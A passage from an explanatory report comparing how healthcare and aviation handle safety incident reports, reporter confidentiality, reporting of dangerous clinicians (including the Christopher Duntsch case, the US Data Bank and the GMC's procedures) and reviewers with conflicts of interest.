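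This is the closest any of the four designs comes to a pilot's route for reporting to NASA, but it covers only serious events, so she could not use it for a near miss. The hospital also learns that somebody has complained, and on a small ward her manager might well guess who.

One early report shows why near misses are worth reporting. In 2005 a Pennsylvania hospital told the Authority that a nurse had put a yellow wristband on a patient, which at that hospital meant "do not resuscitate". The nurse also worked at another hospital, where yellow meant that staff should not draw blood from that arm. When the patient's heart stopped, the team almost withheld treatment, but somebody spotted the mistake. The Authority warned every hospital in the state, and the case helped start a move in several states to agree on what the colours mean. Each hospital's colour code made sense on its own, so neither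 would have found the problem by checking only its own wristbands.

### England's database and its safe space

In England the nurse's report would go into her hospital's software and from there to a national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS), finished replacing an older database with it in 2024. NHS England's clinical staff look for new or under-recognised risks and issue national alerts, which hospitals have to act on. NHS hospitals can also use the database to meet their duty to notify the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, of serious incidents. The nurse's main protection is that reports should not name anyone.

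Alerts do not always work. National alerts about misplaced nasogastric tubes went out from 2005 onwards, but feed kept going into patients' lungs. England's safety investigators published a report on the problem in 2020.

Those investigators now belong to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). According to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), the government set up an investigation branch in 2017, modelled on accident investigators in other industries. HSSIB, which has statutory powers to enter premises and demand documents, replaced that branch in 2023. It investigates a small number of problems in depth. If it chose this one, the nurse could tell its investigators what was wrong with the training, the equipment or the staffing that night, in what the law's supporters call a safe space. HSSIB says that it must not share such evidence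 outside the organisation and that regulators and courts cannot admit it in proceedings, although the High Court can make exceptions.

The government came close to moving this work into the CQC. A review of patient safety by Penny Dash, published in July 2025, found too many overlapping bodies and many recommendations that produced little tangible improvement. It proposed the transfer, and ministers put it in the Health Bill in May 2026. They argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator. They promised to keep the safe space, with a legal barrier between the CQC's investigators and its inspectors. They also promised to delay the transfer until the CQC, which had serious problems, had improved.

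The CQC itself had doubts about the merger with HSSIB. According to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the CQC's evidence to a parliamentary committee described a case in which its regulators would ask the High Court for safe-space material while its investigators opposed them. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports that the CQC had not yet found an arrangement that would fully resolve the conflict, and that it feared knowing about a risk to patients on which it could not act. That second worry is a good one. With an ordinary barrier between departments, inspectors are told not to look at something, but here the same organisation might know that a ward was dangerous and have to send in its inspectors without telling them.

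HSSIB's Dr Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB, as an independent organisation, can investigate any part of the health system (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). It has examined how the regulators work, which it could hardly have done from inside one of them.

In October 2026 ministers dropped the plan to abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. The Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet on 22 October to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. By mid-November the bill had reached the House of Lords, according to the law firm Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), but Parliament had not yet passed it. The bill would abolish NHS England and transfer its patient safety duties to the health secretary, whose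 department sponsors HSSIB. The safe space has survived because the department that had proposed abolishing HSSIB changed its mind.

### Denmark's ban on punishment

Denmark protects staff by limiting what employers and authorities may do with a report. Its Act on Patient Safety took effect in January 2004, and Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed (2024), the country's patient safety society, calls Denmark the first country to introduce a sanction-free system. The law requires a nurse to report, but under a clause quoted by the Health Foundation, a British charity, her report cannot lead to discipline by her employer, action by the supervisory authority or criminal sanctions. The Slovenian Ministry of Health, in slides on the Danish system, adds that nobody may disclose the reporter's identity and that patients and relatives can report too. The hospital's owner analyses the report and acts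 on it, and a version without names goes to the national database, which the authorities use to draw lessons for other hospitals.

This bans more kinds of punishment than the American waiver for pilots because it binds the employer as well as the state. Like the waiver, the clause covers only consequences that follow from the report, so the authorities can still act if the patient complains or a colleague raises the matter separately.

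Denmark also lacks the separation between reporting and regulation required in aviation. According to Patient Safety Learning's *The Danish Patient Safety Authority*, one agency manages the central reporting system, supervises health professionals and grants their registrations. Leape and Abookire thought a government that both collects reports and regulates needed a firewall between the two functions. Denmark's firewall consists of the statute and the rule on identity, so a nurse has to trust that one part of the Authority will ignore information held by another.

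It is hard to tell from the figures whether Danish staff trust the system. Reports from hospitals fell from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). A representative of the patient safety society could not say whether that reflected chance or a real drop in the number of events. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, reviewed the literature, interviewed key people and found no evidence that the Act had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on it. Nobody had measured harm in a way that could have shown an effect, so this finding doesn't show that the Act failed. By 2024 the society was defending the system in a public consultation, warning that a shared language for learning would be lost without it.

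### How much harm the systems miss

A count of reports cannot show how many events went unreported, so the HHS inspector general checked patients' medical records. Reviewers read the records of a national sample of people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65, and listed the harm their care had caused. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. It did this for patients discharged in October 2008, and again for 770 patients discharged in October 2018, among whom the reviewers found 299 harm events. The office published the newer study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in July 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives its details.

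| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| What counted as recorded | An incident report | An entry in any incident reporting or surveillance system |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Events the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

The inspector general presents the fall from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement. It probably is one, but the comparison overstates the hospitals' progress, because the earlier study counted only incident reports, while the later one also counted harm that hospitals found by other means. In the later study, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the recorded events, and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Much of the gain may therefore come from hospitals searching their own data, rather than from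 staff being more willing to report. The "half" in the title is also generous, since hospitals could show that they had recorded only 94 of the 266 events they answered for.

The inspector general's reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events among the 2018 patients, and many of the events caused only temporary harm. But hospitals were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm, so the unrecorded events were not just minor ones.

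The reasons given for unreported events mostly concern what staff think they should report, and have little to do with fear. In the 2012 study, staff had not thought of 62% of all harm events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but this time had not. In the 2025 study, hospitals explained 46% of the missed events by saying that staff did not consider them harm, and 18% by saying that recording such events was not standard practice. Our nurse might well not think the misplaced tube needs reporting, since misplacement is a known risk of the procedure. A list of what to report might change her mind, but a promise of confidentiality would not.

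But those answers came from hospitals, and the 2012 ones from administrators, who are badly placed to know whether a nurse kept quiet out of fear of them. Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) cites the NHS Staff Survey, in which almost 40% of staff did not feel safe raising concerns. CPH Post's article gives a simpler reason for not reporting, which is that a nurse with a patient in danger puts the form off and later forgets it.

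Compulsory reporting to outside bodies worked less well. A companion memorandum, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals had recorded had to be reported to a state or to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for the patients' care. Hospitals had reported 5. They reported only 1 of the 8 events that had to go to states, and the 7 they left out included two deaths and two permanent injuries. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable national rate, and some hospitals had misread the criteria in good faith, but the inspector general's earlier work found a similar pattern. Of 293 harm events in the 2008 sample, state rules required hospitals to report 35, and hospitals reported 3.

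The inspector general recommended in 2012 that federal agencies draw up a list of reportable events. In 2025 it was still asking them to agree on what counts as harm, and that recommendation remains open. It also asked CMS to have hospital inspectors prioritize the rule that requires hospitals to track and fix harm. CMS had not done so when that recommendation was closed in November 2025.

### What the injured patient may know

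Harmed patients object that privilege hides the most candid account of what happened from the people with the best claim to it. In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. Marie Charles's family relied on this right after she suffered a catastrophic neurological injury in a Jacksonville hospital. The hospital handed over some reports and withheld others as patient safety work product. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family and held that the federal Act did not override the state's amendment.

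The patient with the misplaced tube would learn from his medical record that it had been in his lung, but probably not that the ward was two nurses short or that the same thing had happened there twice that month. Those facts might appear only in the nurse's report and the hospital's analysis of it. Hospitals also choose what to prepare for a PSO, so the party that may have caused the injury has a large say in what becomes secret. Even the inspector general's count of voluntary reports to outside bodies leaves out reports to PSOs, because the Act protects them.

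Defenders of privilege reply that staff write candid accounts only because those accounts are protected. Without protection, they argue, a nurse would write two careful lines or nothing, which would not help the injured patient and would leave later patients worse off. They add that the privilege covers only the analysis, so the facts can still be found in the medical record and from witnesses. The inspector general's method gives this some support, since its reviewers found all 299 harm events by reading medical records. But they were trained clinicians who knew what to look for, and a record is much better at showing that harm occurred than why. In one of the unreported deaths, the record showed a five-day delay before surgery on dying intestinal tissue, but it took a physician to recognise that the delay had killed the patient.

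The claim that staff would stop reporting without privilege is plausible but poorly tested. American hospitals have had the privilege since 2005 and still record about a third of the harm. The most common explanation for the unrecorded harm is that nobody thought of it as harm. Patients' advocates cannot show that openness is harmless either, because nobody has compared similar hospitals with and without the privilege.

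Keeping near-miss reports confidential causes little conflict with informing patients, because no patient was injured. For serious harm, the most convincing solution is to tell the patient by a separate route. Pennsylvania's hospitals must write to the patient within seven days of a serious event, while the safety committee's discussions stay confidential. Danish health professionals who learn of an injury that may qualify for compensation must tell the patient and help with the claim, under Patienterstatningen's *Danish Act on the Right to Complain and Receive Compensation*. The American Act of 2005 imposes no such duty, so what an injured patient hears depends on state law, the hospital's accreditor and the hospital.

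## When must a concern about a clinician go to a licensing authority?

In the United States, a hospital must report a doctor or dentist to a national database if it restricts their work for more than 30 days because of poor care or misconduct, or if they resign during an investigation or in exchange for avoiding one. The hospital sends a copy of the report to the state medical board, which licenses doctors. In Britain, individual doctors have the first duty. They must speak up if a colleague may be putting patients at risk, though they usually tell their employer before the regulator. In both countries, many concerns are never reported outside the hospital.

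A reporting system designed for learning can remove names, but a licensing authority can't suspend a surgeon without knowing who he is. It is therefore harder for a colleague to report him to the authority than to file a safety report. A hospital that has lost confidence in one of its doctors may also have reasons to keep quiet.

### What an American hospital has to report

To operate at an American hospital, a surgeon needs clinical privileges, which are the hospital's permission to treat patients there. If a colleague complains, a committee of the hospital's doctors normally examines the surgeon's cases, a process called peer review. The reviewers may be the surgeon's friends or competitors. They can require supervision, suspend the surgeon's privileges, or end them. If patients seem to be in immediate danger, a senior doctor can suspend the surgeon first and let the committee confirm the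 decision later.

The hospital then has 30 days to notify the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which the US Department of Health and Human Services runs. The Data Bank has existed since 1990 so that hospitals can find out what happened at a doctor's previous hospital, but it does not discipline anyone. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years after that. Patients cannot see it. According to an NPDB presentation, it held more than 1.6 million reports by the end of 2021, including reports of malpractice payments and actions against licences.

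The NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* explains which events are reportable. Hospitals must report doctors and dentists, and may report nurses and other staff.

| What happens | Must the hospital report it? |
|---|---|
| It suspends a doctor over quality of care for more than 30 days | Yes |
| It suspends the doctor for 30 days or less | No |
| For more than 30 days, the doctor can operate only with a supervisor present or approving | Yes |
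| A supervisor only reads the records afterwards | No |
| The doctor resigns while the hospital is investigating, for whatever reason | Yes |
| The doctor resigns in return for the hospital not investigating | Yes |
| The doctor withdraws a first application before the hospital decides | Generally no |
| The hospital investigates and does nothing | No |

A hospital that wants to avoid a report can keep the suspension to four weeks or let the doctor resign before anyone opens an investigation. The legality of the second method is disputed. Under the Data Bank's guidance, a hospital must report a doctor who resigns "to avoid investigation". The law firm Hall Render (2019) reads the statute more narrowly, as requiring a report of such a resignation only if the hospital agreed not to investigate in return. The statute's wording supports the firm's reading, which a hospital that fears a lawsuit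 from the departing doctor will probably prefer.

The Data Bank tries to close the gap by defining "investigation" broadly. An investigation runs from when the hospital starts looking into a particular doctor's competence or conduct until it makes a final decision or drops the matter. An inquiry can count even if the doctor doesn't know about it, and the hospital's bylaws don't settle whether it counts. But a routine review of everyone's work does not count, and the hospital generally decides whether a doctor's conduct could have harmed patients.

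Hospitals that fail to report face only a remote risk of penalty. If the government finds that a hospital has substantially failed to report, the hospital can lose, for three years, the legal immunity that protects its peer review decisions. It first gets a notice, a chance to correct the failure and the right to ask for a hearing. WFAA, a Dallas television station, found that two out of three Texas hospitals had never reported a doctor to the Data Bank, and that only half of the nation's 6,500 hospitals ever had. Some of these hospitals are small and may never have suspended anyone for a month, but that is hard to believe of two-thirds of Texas hospitals over three decades.

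### Christopher Duntsch

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in and around Dallas in about two years. He injured 33 of them, two of whom died in hospital. ProPublica reconstructed who knew about him and when.

The University of Tennessee, where Duntsch trained, was the first to know. An anonymous woman complained that he used drugs before seeing patients. University officials asked him to take a drug test, and he disappeared for several days. They then sent him to a programme for impaired physicians and supervised him closely until he finished his training. Frederick Boop, the chief of neurosurgery at his training hospital, described all this in a 2012 phone call that a Texas doctor recorded. But in 2010 Boop had sent a Dallas-area hospital a reference that rated Duntsch's skills "good" or "excellent". A second referee had invested in Duntsch's company. Prosecutors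 later found records of fewer than 100 operations in Duntsch's whole training, compared with about 1,000 for a typical neurosurgery resident.

On 30 December 2011, at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, a surgeon assisting Duntsch, Mark Hoyle, became so alarmed that he either grabbed the scalpel or blocked the incision, and then left the operating room. On 11 January 2012, another assisting surgeon, Randall Kirby, argued with Duntsch over his technique, offered to take over and also left. In February, Duntsch operated on a friend, Jerry Summers, who could not move from the neck down afterwards. The hospital took Duntsch off surgery for three weeks, then let him return for minor procedures. His first patient after that, a teacher called Kellie Martin, bled to death.

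Baylor then reviewed all his cases and decided that he had to leave, but it didn't dismiss him. He resigned on 20 April 2012 with a letter negotiated by lawyers. It stated that "all areas of concern" had been closed and that the hospital had never restricted or suspended his privileges. Baylor didn't notify the Data Bank or the state board.

ProPublica concluded that Baylor had no duty to tell the Data Bank, because Duntsch left voluntarily and had been off work for less than 31 days. That is doubtful under the Data Bank's published guidance, which treats a review of one surgeon's cases as an investigation and requires a hospital to report a resignation during one, however short the suspension. Baylor's lawyers might have argued that the review was over by the time he resigned. State health authorities fined the hospital $100,000 in December 2014 for failing to report, but they withdrew the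 fine a year later and refused to explain why.

Dallas Medical Center then gave Duntsch temporary privileges before it had finished checking his references. On 24 July 2012 he operated on Floella Brown, who lost consciousness the next morning and never regained it. While she was in intensive care, he operated on Mary Efurd. Robert Henderson, the spine surgeon who tried to repair the damage, found a screw in Efurd's spinal canal and one nerve root missing. By the end of the week administrators had told Duntsch that he would not operate there again. They too let him resign without reporting him to the Data Bank. An example in the Data Bank's guidance requires a report even when the privileges are temporary, if the doctor gives them up in exchange for not being investigated. It isn't known whether Dallas Medical Center made such a bargain.

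That summer the Texas Medical Board finally received its first report about Duntsch, from one of its own members, Allan Shulkin, a Dallas lung specialist who had been told about Brown and Efurd. Kirby and Henderson also complained. Duntsch went on operating at an outpatient clinic, where he cut a patient's vocal cords and an artery.

The first Data Bank report on Duntsch, dated 15 January 2013, came from Methodist Hospital in McKinney, which had turned him down six months earlier because of his record at Baylor. The system should have worked from then on, because any hospital considering him would have found the report. University General Hospital in Dallas still gave him privileges, and Kirby learned of it in May from an invitation to a dinner introducing the new neurosurgeon. Duntsch's last patient, Jeff Glidewell, came out of surgery there with a hole in his oesophagus and a sponge sewn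 into the wound.

Kirby wrote the board a five-page letter on 23 June 2013, and at about the same time a television reporter began asking the board questions. On 26 June the board suspended Duntsch's licence. DecisionHealth quotes it as calling him "a continuing threat to the public welfare". The board revoked the licence on 6 December. In 2017 a Dallas jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

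### Why the board waited

The board investigated for about ten months while Duntsch kept operating on patients. The governor of Texas appoints its 19 members, 12 of them doctors and 7 members of the public. Two doctors who served on it at the time gave ProPublica different explanations for the delay.

Shulkin blamed Baylor. He said the board would have met within days to suspend Duntsch during its investigation if the hospital had reported what it knew. This is plausible because the hospital's file would have contained what the board spent months collecting. Irvin Zeitler, a family doctor who chaired the board, said that complications are common in neurosurgery and that members thought it highly unlikely for a newly trained surgeon to be so unskilled. He said a suspension needed a pattern of injuries and that "none of us rushed to judgment". The board's staff seem to have been more willing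 to act than its lawyers. Six months before the suspension, Henderson phoned the lead investigator to beg her to move faster, and she told him she wished they could suspend Duntsch but the board's attorneys would not agree.

Zeitler's concern about fairness was reasonable, because a surgeon who takes on hard cases will have bad results and an unjustified suspension can end a career. But the board had complaints from surgeons who had seen this surgeon's results, and the McKinney hospital had already judged his care substandard. The board's members seem to have treated as improbable something they could have checked by asking how many operations he had done in training.

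Two members' recollections of one case are weak evidence about the boards of fifty states, but a later Dallas case suggests that the delay wasn't unique. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why Dallas doctor accused of tampering with IV bags* describes an anaesthetist, Raynaldo Ortiz, who gave up his privileges at one facility and kept practising at another. The Texas board disciplined him over a 2020 incident only weeks before his arrest on suspicion of tampering with patients' drips. Robert Oshel, a retired associate director of the Data Bank, complained that it is easier to find out about a recalled toaster than a dangerous doctor.

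### How many doctors report a colleague

Kirby and Henderson were unusually persistent. The best evidence on doctors in general is a 2009 survey by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010), reported in *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*. They randomly selected 500 American doctors from each of seven specialties and mailed each a questionnaire with $20. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 (64%) replied.

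The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires doctors to report impaired or incompetent colleagues, and many states require it by law when the cause is alcohol, drugs or illness. In one survey of doctors, 64% completely agreed that they should report every such colleague. Of all those surveyed, 309 (17%) said that in the past three years they had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent doctor in their own hospital or practice, and 204 of them (67%) said they had reported the most recent one.

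| Group of doctors who knew of such a colleague | Reported the most recent one |
|---|---|
| Working in a hospital or clinic | 76% |
| Working alone or with one partner | 44% |
| Trained in the United States | 73% |
| Trained abroad | 45% |
| From an under-represented minority | 47% |
| From other ethnic groups | 68% |

DesRoches and colleagues suspect that doctors in small practices fear losing the referrals they depend on from other doctors, and that outsiders in the profession feel more exposed to retaliation. The survey couldn't test either idea, and some groups were small, with only 27 minority doctors among the 309.

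The researchers also asked all 309 whether they had kept quiet for particular reasons at any time in those three years. Nineteen per cent had done so because they thought somebody else was dealing with the problem, 15% because they thought a report would change nothing, and 12% because they feared retribution. Ten per cent had not considered it their job, and 9% had thought the colleague would be punished too harshly. These are shares of everyone who knew of such a colleague, including those who reported the latest case, so they understate how common each reason was among those who stayed silent. As with unreported harm in hospitals, fear was not the most common reason.

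The 67% figure probably overstates how often doctors report incompetent colleagues, because some will not have admitted to keeping quiet. The survey also counted reports to the doctor's own hospital, so it does not show how many cases reached a licensing board. Baylor's surgeons could all have reported Duntsch to Baylor without the board hearing about it. However, nobody checked whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some may only have preferred a different treatment. Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues* quotes an editorial by Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association's ethics institute, who called the results "jarring".

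In an earlier survey by the same Massachusetts group, 96% of 1,662 doctors agreed that they should report such colleagues, but 45% of those who had met one had not done so, according to Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues*. Support fell to 64% in the later survey mostly because the researchers had reworded questions that nearly everyone agreed with and counted only those who agreed completely. The rewording may also explain some of the apparent rise in reporting, from 55% to 67%.

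*Would You Report an Impaired Physician?* (Reese, 2018) describes a newer Medscape ethics survey in which four out of five doctors said they would report an impaired colleague. They were predicting their own behavior, and the older surveys give good reason to discount their predictions.

### The British duty to speak up

The General Medical Council (GMC) registers the United Kingdom's doctors and can restrict or end their right to practise. The GMC's *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety* tells doctors to ask for advice if they think a colleague may be unfit to practise and a risk to patients. They can ask another colleague, a defence body (which gives doctors legal help) or the GMC. A doctor who is still worried must report the matter in line with workplace policy. The GMC uses "must" for duties that doctors have to meet or be able to justify not meeting.

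So the report usually goes to the hospital. *Annex 2*, a set of examples from the CQC, the hospital inspectorate, describes a trainee who sees a consultant handle instruments aggressively and panic at the blood loss. The inspectorate advises the hospital's medical director to act urgently. The consultant's employer therefore reviews the case first, as Baylor did with Duntsch, though the trainee may also go to the GMC. Pulse's *GMC to update its advice for doctors reporting patient safety concerns* reports that the GMC has consulted on the first significant changes to its guidance on reporting such concerns since 2012, partly to make it easier to speak up.

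In 2025 the GMC received 10,717 complaints from members of the public and only 190 from doctors' employers, according to Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors*. The employers' complaints are presumably better founded, because somebody has already looked into them. The figures do not show how many concerns employers handled themselves, or how well.

GMC staff first screen the concerns they receive, and can open an investigation only if the information raises a question about whether the doctor poses a current and continuing risk to the public, including to patients' safety or public confidence in the profession. The GMC announced that its staff assessed 13,465 concerns in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, and closed 12,146 of them because they fell below the legal threshold for a full investigation.

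In a full investigation, the GMC takes witness statements, commissions expert opinions and may have the doctor's health or performance assessed. It then sends the doctor detailed allegations and the supporting evidence, and the doctor can reply. Two senior GMC officials, one a doctor and one not, read everything and decide whether there is a realistic prospect of proving both the facts and that the doctor is unfit to practise. They sent 184 cases to a tribunal in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Press Round Up* (2026). Of the cases before tribunals that year, 90% involved misconduct (such as dishonesty), criminal convictions or both, rather than clinical skill.

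Pulse's *GMC fitness-to-practise hearings taking nearly two years to process* reports that a review of the GMC covering the year to September 2025 found that cases took a median of 95 weeks and that 180 had been open for three years or more. These delays make interim orders important, because the GMC can ask a tribunal to suspend a doctor or put conditions on their work while an investigation continues. In 2015 tribunals heard 522 new requests, imposed conditions in 359, suspended the doctor in 49 and refused an order in 114, according to Pearl (2016), *A unique regulatory model for doctors*. These figures suggest that British regulators often restrict doctors before proving anything, but seldom stop them from working altogether.

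### Why the GMC no longer judges its own cases

Until 2012 the General Medical Council (GMC) both investigated doctors and ran the hearings that decided their cases. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1974 and 1998, and the Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Dame Janet Smith, examined how he had escaped detection. Choong notes in *The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service* that only the GMC could remove or suspend a doctor's right to practise, which made its procedures crucial. In her report of December 2004, Smith recommended that a body independent of the GMC should decide the cases.

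An organisation that spends two years building a case against a doctor will find it hard to judge that case impartially. The doctor has reason to doubt that the hearing is fair, and if the doctor is cleared, the patient can just as easily suspect the profession of protecting one of its members. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, thought that separating investigation from judgment would raise confidence among both doctors and patients.

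The government went further than Smith had asked and created a new adjudicator outside the GMC. The new body was due to take over hearings in April 2011, but the next government decided it cost too much and abolished it. In 2012 the GMC instead set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which became a statutory committee at the end of 2015.

Each tribunal has three members, including at least one doctor and one person from outside the profession. In early 2016 the service could draw on 146 doctors, 113 lay members and 20 legally qualified chairs. The GMC has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The members decide the facts, then whether the doctor is still unfit to practise, and then what to do about it. Tribunals decided new cases for 239 doctors in 2015. They struck off 72, suspended 95 and found 38 fit to practise. Hearings are normally public.

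Pearl, the tribunal service's first chair, compares the arrangement to a wall inside one organisation. The service remains part of the GMC, and the Law Commissions called it only "a major step towards" separation. The GMC gained the right to appeal to the High Court against its tribunals' decisions, which it had lacked when it ran the hearings itself. Pearl takes this as proof that the two sides are apart. It does show that the tribunals can make decisions the GMC disagrees with, but the separation still depends on how one organisation manages itself.

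Ministers have left this design in place. *Consultation On The General Medical Council Legislative Framework Reform* (Odysseos, 2026) describes a draft law under which the service would get a shorter name and stay a committee of the GMC. The GMC would keep its right of appeal, and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees health regulators, would gain the power to challenge interim decisions, according to *Mann recommendations agreed in consultation on GMC overhaul*. A further government consultation on who should oversee these decisions runs from 3 December 2026 to 11 February 2027.

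### What happens to the reporter's name

NASA can remove a pilot's name from her report and return it to her because nobody will lose a licence over what she reported. A doctor who could lose a licence is entitled to know the allegations and challenge the evidence. In Britain, the GMC would send the doctor any witness statement it relied on, including the witness's name. DesRoches and colleagues want reporting systems to protect the names of doctors who report, and to tell those doctors in confidence what came of their reports, since so many expect nothing to happen. Those aims suit the first call to a regulator much better than the hearing.

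How much a reporter's anonymity matters depends on the evidence. Anyone could have reported Duntsch's surgery on Mary Efurd to the Texas board anonymously, because her X-rays and what Henderson found when he reopened the wound would have been enough evidence without the reporter's testimony. Other evidence existed only in people's memories. Hoyle had watched Duntsch cut a ligament that surgeons normally leave alone, and Kyle Kissinger, a nurse at Dallas Medical Center, noticed that Duntsch had pinpoint pupils and had worn the same scrubs for three days. A board could hardly use either man's observations against Duntsch without a witness he could question.

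The Duntsch case also includes a false accusation. After the operation that paralysed him, Summers told several nurses that he and Duntsch had taken cocaine the night before. Baylor ordered a drug test. Summers later admitted under oath that he had invented the story because he felt abandoned. Duntsch was a danger to patients for other reasons, but an innocent doctor facing the same claim in an unsigned note alone would have had a hard time disproving it.

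Some American doctors say that colleagues abuse anonymous reports. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of about 120 physicians, in which only 27.9% said they were always told when someone filed a report about them. One respondent wrote that the department chair "targets enemies". The comments suggest that the survey attracted people with grievances, so the percentages are weak evidence about doctors in general.

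Clinicians who report concerns under their own names can be threatened with referral themselves. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how a hospital in Chester handled concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted in 2023 of murdering babies there. Lowden (2026) reports in *GMC referral ‘must never be used as a weapon’, says regulator* that the Inquiry found doctors who had raised concerns about her had been threatened with referral to the General Medical Council (GMC). The GMC called this "deeply concerning". British law protects disclosures about danger to patients, but it couldn't stop a manager from making the threat, and a threatened doctor would have known that clearing their name might take nearly two years.

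## How do aviation and medicine handle reviewers with a stake in the case?

Aviation and medicine mostly let people with a stake in a case help review it, but limit what they can decide. They have little choice, because Boeing's engineers know more about a 737 than anyone else, and in a small town the only doctors able to judge a surgeon may be his competitors. American airlines share decisions about pilots' reports with the pilots' union and the regulator. Crash investigators accept facts from manufacturers but write the findings themselves. US law stops insurers and regulators from running the organisations that collect hospitals' safety reports. British hospitals must replace the senior doctor who oversees a colleague if the two have a conflict of interest.

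### The airline, the union and the regulator

The captain who climbed 400 feet past her assigned altitude can report it to NASA and, at many airlines, to an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee of three people considers her ASAP report: a manager from the airline, a representative of the pilots' union and an FAA inspector. None of them is impartial. The manager has a reason to avoid faulting the airline's pilot training, the union representative is there to protect her, and the inspector works for the agency that could fine her.

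All three reviewers must agree on whether to accept the report and on what she should do about the mistake, such as extra training. Each must be able to accept the decision in the interest of safety, even if they don't think it's the best one. The FAA warns that the programme will fail if the reviewers' bosses overrule them. If the reviewers can't agree about an apparent violation, or about a pilot's qualifications or medical fitness, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept the report.

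Once the committee accepts the report and the captain finishes her training, the FAA takes no action against her, and the airline cannot use what she wrote to discipline her. The committee must reject reports that involve reckless or deliberate violations, crime, drugs, alcohol or lying.

The committee has much less power over the airline. If the captain's mistake came from a confusing checklist, the committee can recommend a new one, but the airline may change or reject the recommendation as long as the programme's database records why. A manager chosen by the airline maintains that database and sometimes also sits on the committee as the airline's representative, which the FAA calls "not ideal". Any of the three parties can leave the programme at any time. In 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed because the union and the company could not agree on how far it should protect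 pilots from discipline.

The design depends on the regulator and the airline wanting different things. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a related programme for companies that disclose their own violations, that it had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselages of some of its aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance let 46 of these aircraft make 1,451 more flights before the airline inspected them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2008 that the supervisor's office had become too collaborative with the airline. Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA was a former inspector from that office. Two other inspectors objected and eventually took the matter to Congress. An ASAP committee could fail in the same way if its inspector and its airline manager were old colleagues, because its only protection against one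 member's bias is another member's disagreement.

### Manufacturers in crash investigations

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It could not do this without outside help, so it makes companies and unions "parties" to its investigations, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. The board chooses the parties for their expertise, except for the FAA, which is a party by law.

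Parties to an NTSB investigation send engineers and pilots to help establish the facts, and they must share what they know with one another. They may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the report and its board members vote on it in public. According to slides published by the National Academies, the NTSB does not admit plaintiffs, lawyers or insurers as parties, and courts cannot use its final report as evidence. Both rules are meant to keep the lawsuit that usually follows a crash from influencing the investigation.

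Neither field entirely excludes people with a stake in the case. The Los Angeles Times (1999) pointed out that an airline preparing to defend itself against victims' families gets valuable access to the inquiry that the families do not have. Companies can also try to influence the result at the end. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* noted concern that industry was lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings.

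TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators suspected that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove this. It later emerged that Boeing had studied flammable vapour in the centre tank of the 747's military version and had not given the NTSB the study.

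Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB, defended the system to Salon (1999), saying he could not recall a single case of a party withholding information. He thought the conflicts of interest were useful because each party wanted to shift the blame but had to convince the others, under an NTSB investigator, to succeed. The ASAP committee is based on the same idea. His argument is reasonable for evidence that every party can see, but it does not help with a document that only one party has. TWA and the pilots' union had good reason to want Boeing's study, but they didn't know it existed.

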